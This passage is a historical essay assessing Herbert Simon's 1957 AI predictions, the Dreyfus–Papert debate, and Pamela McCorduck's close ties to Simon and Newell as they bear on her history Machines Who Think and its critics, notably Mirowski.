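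Simon explained the delay in an interview that Astrobiology Magazine assembled from his earlier statements after his death, and which Vox (2003), in *Article*, copied to a chess forum. He said he had been "a little too far-sighted" and that the machines of the time were too slow. A player in the middle of a game has 30 or 40 possible moves, so one move by each side leads to about 1,000 positions, two moves by each to a million and three to a billion. This is a reasonable explanation of why chess is hard, but a weak defense of the forecast. Simon knew in 1957 that computers were slow, and heuristics were supposed to make up for it by cutting down the search, but they evidently did not cut it down enough.

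No computer had proved an important new theorem by the deadline either. The closest match Sullivan could find in 1997 was the solution to the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had puzzled mathematicians for more than sixty years. Software at Argonne National Laboratory found the proof in 1996, 29 years after the deadline, but a person had proposed the theorem. AI systems have since solved other problems that had been open for decades, so the forecast has come true, at least for questions that people had already posed.

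The music prediction is harder to score because it depends on critics. One favorable judge of the ILLIAC pieces was not enough in 1957, and nothing clearly met the standard by 1967. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) counted only the chess prediction as fulfilled and remarked that nobody seemed to listen to computer music. People now listen to it, and computers write songs on request in almost any style, but critics still disagree about its aesthetic value. The prediction is best judged to have missed its 1967 deadline, and whether it has been fulfilled since then is still unsettled in 2026.

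The prediction about psychology had not come true by its deadline, partly for practical reasons. Gigerenzer and Goldstein looked at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which was sympathetic to Simon's ideas and had its own computer. In 1965–66 the computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. As late as 1969 the center had run no simulations of thinking. Even at Carnegie Mellon, Simon recalled, most of the younger psychologists he tried to recruit "did not become believers." Attitudes changed after personal computers reached laboratories in the late 1970s.

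Psychologists now routinely describe the mind as processing information, and many build computer models of it. But most of their theories are still not programs, so the prediction has come true only under a broad definition of what counts as a description of a program.

Simon was therefore right about what was possible in chess and mathematics but wrong about all four dates. The dates matter because a ten-year forecast is a claim about how hard a problem is, and a manager who had planned around this one in 1957 would probably have retired before it came true. Simon and Newell were also partly wrong about the method, since the systems now proving theorems rely on neural networks.

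### Dreyfus and the missed dates

Hubert Dreyfus went further. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, he ridiculed the researchers' grand predictions and suggested that the failures were signs AI would soon reach its limit. He also accused Simon of boasting about successes while hiding difficulties.

Seymour Papert of MIT replied to Dreyfus two months after the ten years ran out. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) separated three claims that he thought Dreyfus had treated as one: that computers have limits in principle, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limits lay just beyond what programs could already do. Evidence of stagnation would not establish either of the other two. Papert added that Dreyfus had taken most of his list of difficulties from Simon and Newell's papers, which presented them as technical problems with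 particular programs, and had declared them obstacles for every possible program. He also reported that a computer had beaten Dreyfus at chess while one of his papers was in press.

This answers the charge of concealment well. But Papert also wrote that critics could more easily accuse Simon of publicly underestimating the field's potential. That is hard to accept, because four of Simon's public forecasts had recently failed.

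Dreyfus later conceded, in a letter to The New York Review of Books, that a catalogue of AI's failures does not prove intelligent machines impossible. His better argument, which did not depend on dates, was that a program might answer questions about toy blocks but would not be intelligent without any idea of giving, needing or wanting. He added that it may be impossible to spell out such ideas in the explicit form a computer needs. *AI prediction case study 2* credits him with often being right, and for the right reasons, about problems such as ambiguity in language, but faults him for concluding that AI might be near its limit. Dreyfus judged the programs of the 1960s more accurately than Simon did, but he was further off about what digital computers would eventually do.

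McCorduck debated Dreyfus at Berkeley in May 1976. She had collected statements by nineteenth-century doctors and philosophers that women could never think, and she compared them with what a philosopher might say about machines. The audience laughed and Dreyfus was furious. The comparison is a fair warning against confident statements about what others can never do, but it does not address his argument about context. When she interviewed him that July, she pressed him on that argument, and by her account he admitted that some of his points were weak. In *Machines Who Think* she wrote that his derisive tone had "estranged anyone he might have enlightened," which implies she thought he had something to teach.

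Her best reply came in 2004, when Dreyfus called in to a radio program where she was a guest. The best vehicle in a recent race for self-driving cars had covered only 7.4 miles of a 142-mile course, and he took this as proof that machines would never manage it. McCorduck answered that science often advances in small steps and that the cars might go ten miles the next year. Several finished the course in 2005. She also repeated a joke from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, that a more accurate title for Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* would be *What First-Order Logical Rule-Based Systems Without Learning Can't Do*. Even with that narrower title, Dreyfus's criticism would apply to much of the AI of his day, including Newell and Simon's, because it relied on explicit rules.

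### What would be left for people

Newell expected machines to leave people less to do than Simon's 1960 essay suggested. In the mid-1970s he told McCorduck that machines would keep getting smarter and that there would not be much left for humans. He called the common reassurance that machines and humans would each do what they do best "bullshit." Comparative advantage doesn't really refute his prediction, because it implies that people will have something useful to do as long as machines are scarce, but not that there will be much of it or that it will pay well.

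Simon liked to ask a more extreme question. If computers, which he called "beasties," shared human values, were less prone to human frailty and could carry those values on better than people can, should people vote to let the computers replace them? Asking this had once nearly got him thrown out of a dinner party at Yale. In November 1974 he asked McCorduck, who wrote in her journal that she "didn't reject it out of hand, which astonished him." She wrote that she would welcome a new form of intelligence living alongside people, and Simon told her she was no real humanist.

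By the time she wrote her memoir, McCorduck had two reservations. Human values are elastic, so it is unclear which version the machines would preserve, and the machines might have values of their own. Simon's question assumes that they would not, although this is what a voter would most need to settle. McCorduck wrote that Simon would have agreed with her, but she gave no evidence that he ever said so.

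She also asked why Simon, Newell, McCarthy and Minsky never shared the fears about AI that the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk later expressed. Part of her answer was that success seemed very far off, so it was better to leave the problems to the people who would face them than to write rules that would become outdated.

This fits the 1970s better than it fits Simon's or Minsky's earlier views. In 1957 and 1960, Simon was giving machines ten or twenty years. In 1961, as Muehlhauser records, Minsky said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" and that he believed Simon agreed. But in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% thought adult human-level intelligence was more than fifty years away, though 27% still expected it within twenty.

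McCorduck's other reason was that the four men were realists who thought technology had done far more good than harm and saw no reason for AI to be different. She wrote that they expected major adjustments but believed sensible governments would provide economic security and people would find satisfying things to do. That possibly answers Newell's worry about work, but it is a weaker answer to Simon's question, because no earlier technology was a candidate to replace the people who made it.

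## How far friendship shaped the portrait, and what critics said

McCorduck met Simon in 1971, and they were already friends when she interviewed him for *Machines Who Think* in 1974. He stopped at her house on his way home almost every week, and they talked over sherry, once for three and a half hours. They discussed AI, languages, painting, music and his colleagues' failings. McCorduck wrote that some of the laughter on the interview tapes came from "two flirts," though she remembered the conversations as cerebral. In February 1974 she wrote in her journal that Traub had teased her during one of Simon's lectures because he knew she had "a sweet tooth for Herb."

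Traub also ran the department in which Newell and Simon worked, and Simon sat on the university's board of trustees. McCorduck believed that Newell, Simon and their colleague Raj Reddy agreed to help with her book partly to keep her busy, so that she wouldn't try to take Traub away from Pittsburgh. Simon also taught her much of what she knew about the subject. She began her reading for the book with *Computers and Thought* and then read Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), which she called a brilliant little classic.

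The friendship lasted after she left. In 1983 Simon received an honorary degree from Columbia, where Traub now worked, and the provost gave a speech that McCorduck had largely written. Simon leaned over and asked if she knew whose ideas those were. She answered that they were Simon's, "recycled by McCorduck," and he corrected her by adding Newell and Alan Perlis, the department's other founder. She dedicated *The Universal Machine* (1985) partly to Simon and thought about writing his biography, but he warned her away from anything personal. He later wrote an autobiography and sent her the draft. She was surprised that it contained the kind of confession she could not have printed.

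### Who paid for the book

McCorduck had trouble raising money. The Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation both found the project interesting but gave her nothing, and the NSF pointed out that she was not a trained historian of science. The National Endowment for the Humanities turned her down at once. Then someone at MIT gave money anonymously. She suspected Newell or Reddy, but both denied it. She learned only after publication that the donor was Ed Fredkin, a computer scientist whose private foundation supported unusual projects.

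McCorduck interviewed Fredkin, but in 1979 she didn't know he was her patron, so she couldn't have named him or set out to please him. She knew only that the money came from someone at one of the main centers of AI research, which is a reason for some caution about the book's general friendliness to the field. The funding has little bearing on her treatment of Simon, since Fredkin was at MIT, Carnegie Mellon's rival.

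### Mirowski's review

The most serious criticism of the book came from Philip Mirowski, an economist and historian at the University of Notre Dame, who reviewed it in AI Magazine in Winter 2003. He began by saying that no other history of AI had been more successful, and that most later ones had taken both their chronology and their story from McCorduck. But he called her history "very internalist," meaning that she told it through AI's own ideas and people, with little about funding, institutions or neighboring fields. He also thought Simon's viewpoint dominated it. He wrote that McCorduck had conceded that her account was personal, but had not revealed how far her friendships at Carnegie Mellon had colored it.

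The memoir supports Mirowski's account of how close those friendships were. Readers could expect opinions from the 1979 subtitle, *A Personal Inquiry into the History and Prospects of Artificial Intelligence*, but they couldn't tell from it that McCorduck's husband headed the department where two of her main subjects worked, or that one of them came by for sherry. She described all this in 2019, sixteen years after Mirowski complained and long after both subjects had died.

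Mirowski is less convincing about Simon's dominance. He cites four signs of it: the central place of symbol processing, the choice of the Dartmouth workshop as the turning point, the disdain for philosophers, and the treatment of the mathematician John von Neumann.

The first is the strongest. In her outline of the final chapter, McCorduck wrote that AI's central claim, that a physical system can embody symbols, could do for the study of mind what evolution did for biology. Newell had tried out this comparison on her in an interview, seen her face light up and remarked, "You like that." So she did take a big idea from Pittsburgh, though from Newell at least as much as from Simon. She also covered more than their approach, with one chapter on attempts to build intelligence from simulated nerve cells and others on robots, language, vision and a program that helped organic chemists.

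McCorduck's choice of Dartmouth as a turning point is weak evidence of Simon's influence. McCarthy and Minsky organized the workshop and invited Newell and Simon as an afterthought. Simon dated the anniversary to December 15, 1955, when he worked out a proof by hand, and a historian who took her turning points from him would probably have chosen that date. Papert had attacked Dreyfus at length from MIT in 1968, so McCorduck could have picked up her disdain for the philosophers there as easily as in Pittsburgh.

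McCorduck presented von Neumann, who helped design some of the first computers, as believing that computers would never think. Mirowski replied that von Neumann doubted only the plan to copy human minds, and that he spent his last decade interested in machines that would help people think. If Mirowski is right, McCorduck misjudged von Neumann, but Mirowski offered no evidence that the mistake came from Simon.

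### What Shaw told her

Mirowski complained mainly that McCorduck had left out operations research. By his count she mentioned it only twice, once in connection with Babbage and once as the profession Simon was addressing when he made his 1957 predictions. Yet Shaw had told her in an interview on June 16, 1975, that he had seen AI as "a way of going beyond the limits of operations research" and of the well-specified problems that computers could then handle. He contrasted this with the threatening machines of science fiction.

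Mirowski overstated slightly when he wrote that Shaw had explicitly rejected McCorduck's story of an ancient dream come true. Shaw was describing his own motives, and someone who sets out to improve on operations research can still belong to a long line of people who tried to make minds. But McCorduck had denied that AI began in a search for solutions to practical problems, and she should have addressed Shaw's account, because he was one of the Logic Theorist's three creators and had told her that, for him, it did. His memory was about twenty years old by then, but it agrees with what Simon told the operations researchers in 1957.

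The omission is also awkward for Mirowski, because Simon himself insisted on the connection between AI and operations research. In a 1987 article that Mirowski quotes, Simon traced AI back almost to the beginnings of operations research. He wrote that for some years after 1955 people applied both to management problems, until the fields separated around 1960. He also told McCorduck that he and Newell had come out of the behavioral sciences, economics and operations research. If McCorduck had been following Simon, the subject would be in the book. Mirowski noticed the difficulty and wrote that Simon's observation "unaccountably" received no attention.

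McCorduck's literary thesis is a better explanation. A history that begins with Hephaestus can easily include the golem and Frankenstein's monster, but Air Force logistics is harder to fit in. The thesis was also her own, not the founders'. In a 2019 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, she said she didn't think a wish to "forge the gods" had driven them. She said Newell and Simon were cognitive psychologists who wanted to simulate parts of human intelligence, and Minsky just thought AI was a really cool thing to do.

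Mirowski used operations research to explain several things that McCorduck had left unexplained. He argued that by the mid-1950s its practitioners risked becoming specialists on a par with accountants. In his account, Newell and Simon wanted to reach the ill-structured problems of chief executives and generals, and they stayed vague about whether their programs would imitate people or assist them because this helped a new field get started. He also used operations research to explain why AI found early homes in places such as business schools. He pointed to shared mathematics too, since a chess program that looks ahead through moves and replies uses much the same decision trees as game theory.

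The shared mathematics is good evidence of a connection, but the claim about deliberate vagueness is harder to accept. Mirowski relied partly on an admission he attributed to Newell in a later history, and partly on Minsky. In October 1974, Minsky told McCorduck that Newell and Simon "have always pretended" to be interested in how humans work, while his own group pretended not to care. Minsky's remark sounds like a joke about rivals, and it is hard to reconcile with the end of Newell's career, when he tried to build a complete theory of the human mind.

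The omission of military money is more damaging. Mirowski described early AI as overwhelmingly dependent on it, especially on the Defense Department's research agency between 1962 and 1975. The officials who funded the work justified it as a contribution to command, communications and logistics. Mirowski even proposed treating a 1950 meeting at RAND, rather than Dartmouth, as the turning point. The group that met there called its subject "Applied Robotology." McCorduck wrote in her memoir that AI cost colossal sums by the standards of the time, but she was interested in the burden of raising them. Her chapters on the Logic Theorist present RAND mainly as the owner of a good computer. Deference to Simon doesn't explain this either, since his autobiography is open about his work with the Air Force.

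Mirowski brought his own thesis to the review, in which he cited his just-published *Machine Dreams* (2002), a history of how the computer and wartime operations research changed economics. His account fits Newell, Shaw and Simon well but the other founders less well. According to McCorduck, McCarthy decided to build thinking machines after hearing lectures at Caltech in 1948 that compared the computer with the brain, and Minsky got the ambition from two researchers who studied nerve cells. Mirowski connected both men to operations research rather indirectly, through their early ties to von Neumann. He also attributed Britain's slow start in AI to the modest, low-technology style of its operations research, although a shortage of money and computers might explain it equally well.

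### The 2004 edition

The anniversary edition appeared soon after the review. *Pamela McCorduck and A.K. Peters (eds): Machines who think* (2004), a review by Richard Ennals in the journal AI & Society, called it brave to reprint a book unchanged after 25 years. (The title wrongly lists the publisher, A.K. Peters, as a second editor.) Because the text was unchanged, the original chapters still left out what Shaw had told McCorduck.

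On her website, McCorduck quoted Mirowski's opening praise and stopped just before his criticism. Authors often do this, but anyone who saw only the extract would have thought the review was favorable. McCorduck's publisher advertised the book with an endorsement from Simon, who called it "the most reliable source on the first couple of decades." Simon was well placed to judge because he had been there, but he was also one of the book's heroes, so his approval is not evidence against the charge that she had adopted his point of view.

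### How she treated her friends

McCorduck's friendship with Simon and Newell did not keep her from writing candidly about them. In *Herbert Simon*, she mentioned Simon's reputation for a bad temper, his rivalries and his lifelong enemies, and was skeptical of his defense of the 1957 predictions. She suspected that his psychological needs had left little room for his children, though she called this speculation. She also thought that Newell's exacting devotion to science had been hard on his wife, Noël.

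In *A Turning Point*, the memoir's chapter on the end of her time in Pittsburgh, McCorduck describes a conversation with Simon two days after he won the Nobel in October 1978. He told her that winning might take the edge off his competitiveness. When she asked what he meant, he said he could stop worrying about who else got the prize. She recounts this alongside her delight at his win and the hug he gave her.

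Her candor has limits. She published all this eighteen years after Simon died, and she sometimes turned a fault into a compliment, as when she attributed some of the hostility toward him to jealousy: "Nobody needed to be that good at so many things." She also criticized his personality and forecasts but rarely questioned his scientific ideas.

Her exaggerated claim that Newell's Soar was an ancestor of AlphaZero is an example of the problem. She based it partly on the fact that Newell described intelligence in levels and that deep learning, the method behind AlphaZero, also uses levels. But the word has a different meaning in each case. Newell's levels are ways of describing the same machine. An engineer can describe a computer by its electrical parts, by the symbols its programs manipulate or, at the top level, by its knowledge and goals. In deep learning, the levels are the layers of a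 neural network, which are parts of the machine. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers it receives from the previous one.

A better comparison, which McCorduck didn't make, is that AlphaZero and Soar both reuse the results of their searches. AlphaZero looks ahead through possible moves, then trains its network on what the search found so that its first guesses improve. Soar stores the results of a search for later use. This similarity in strategy doesn't mean that one program descended from the other. In her chapter on Newell, McCorduck herself traces deep learning to Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks at Toronto in the 1980s, at about the time Newell was lecturing on Soar.

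McCorduck was Newell's friend, and affection probably contributed to her mistake in his favor, since she wrote that she regretted he hadn't lived to see recent work on the brain and AI. But she admired nearly everyone in the field. In *The Male Gaze*, another chapter of the memoir, she named eleven people whose vision had enchanted her, from Simon and Newell to the painter Harold Cohen. Her enthusiasm for AI would have led her to overrate Soar somewhat even if she had never met Newell.

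### Other readers

An anonymous reader of the manuscript of McCorduck's book objected to its reliance on personal reactions and opinions. The objection shook her editor's confidence, and she and the editor argued over changes for months. McCorduck answered that personal reactions were the point, and that the reader's report was itself made up almost entirely of them.

When *Machines Who Think* came out in 1979, Newell sent McCorduck three single-spaced pages about it. He wrote that he liked it better than any other history, but that she should not have ignored linguistics and psychology, because that "distorts things improperly." His criticism counts against the idea that she simply wrote down what her friends in Pittsburgh wanted, since psychology was their own field. McCorduck wondered if the omission also explained the hostility of Roger Schank, a Yale researcher on language and computers,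 who once swore at her when he saw her in the audience at a presentation about his company.

McCorduck was most pleased by Philip Morrison's review in Scientific American in March 1980. By her account, he called the book splendid, judicious and "a fine study." Her editor at W. H. Freeman told her that Morrison usually avoided the firm's books because of its connection with the magazine, and took the exception as a sign of how much he liked this one. The connection is also a reason to give his praise a little less weight. She mentions no such connection with Nature, whose review of the new edition in 2004 was as warm and praised its "verve, wit, intelligence and perception."

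Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT was a hostile critic, but his quarrel was with the promises and purposes of AI. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not hand certain tasks to computers even if computers could do them. McCorduck discussed his book and the responses to it in her chapter on the ethics of AI. Reviewing *The Fifth Generation* for The New York Review of Books in 1983, he complained of "the foggy language of the computer enthusiasts" and cited Simon and Newell's claims of 1958 as his example. He evidently counted McCorduck among the enthusiasts, with some reason, but the review is weak evidence about the accuracy of her history.

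McCarthy's reaction is even harder to use. At an anniversary of his Stanford laboratory, someone asked him why computer scientists didn't write their own histories. He said that it wasn't their job and that the existing histories weren't very good. McCorduck concluded that he must never have liked hers, and hoped he meant only that it was out of date. But he didn't name a book, and hers wasn't the only history.

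Later writers have made good use of McCorduck's interviews, sometimes against her. Mirowski took Shaw's remark about operations research and Minsky's joke about Newell and Simon from her transcripts, and Simon cited her interviews in his memoir of Newell. The collection at Carnegie Mellon includes audio cassettes of Newell and Simon, so historians can also hear what she asked and how they answered.
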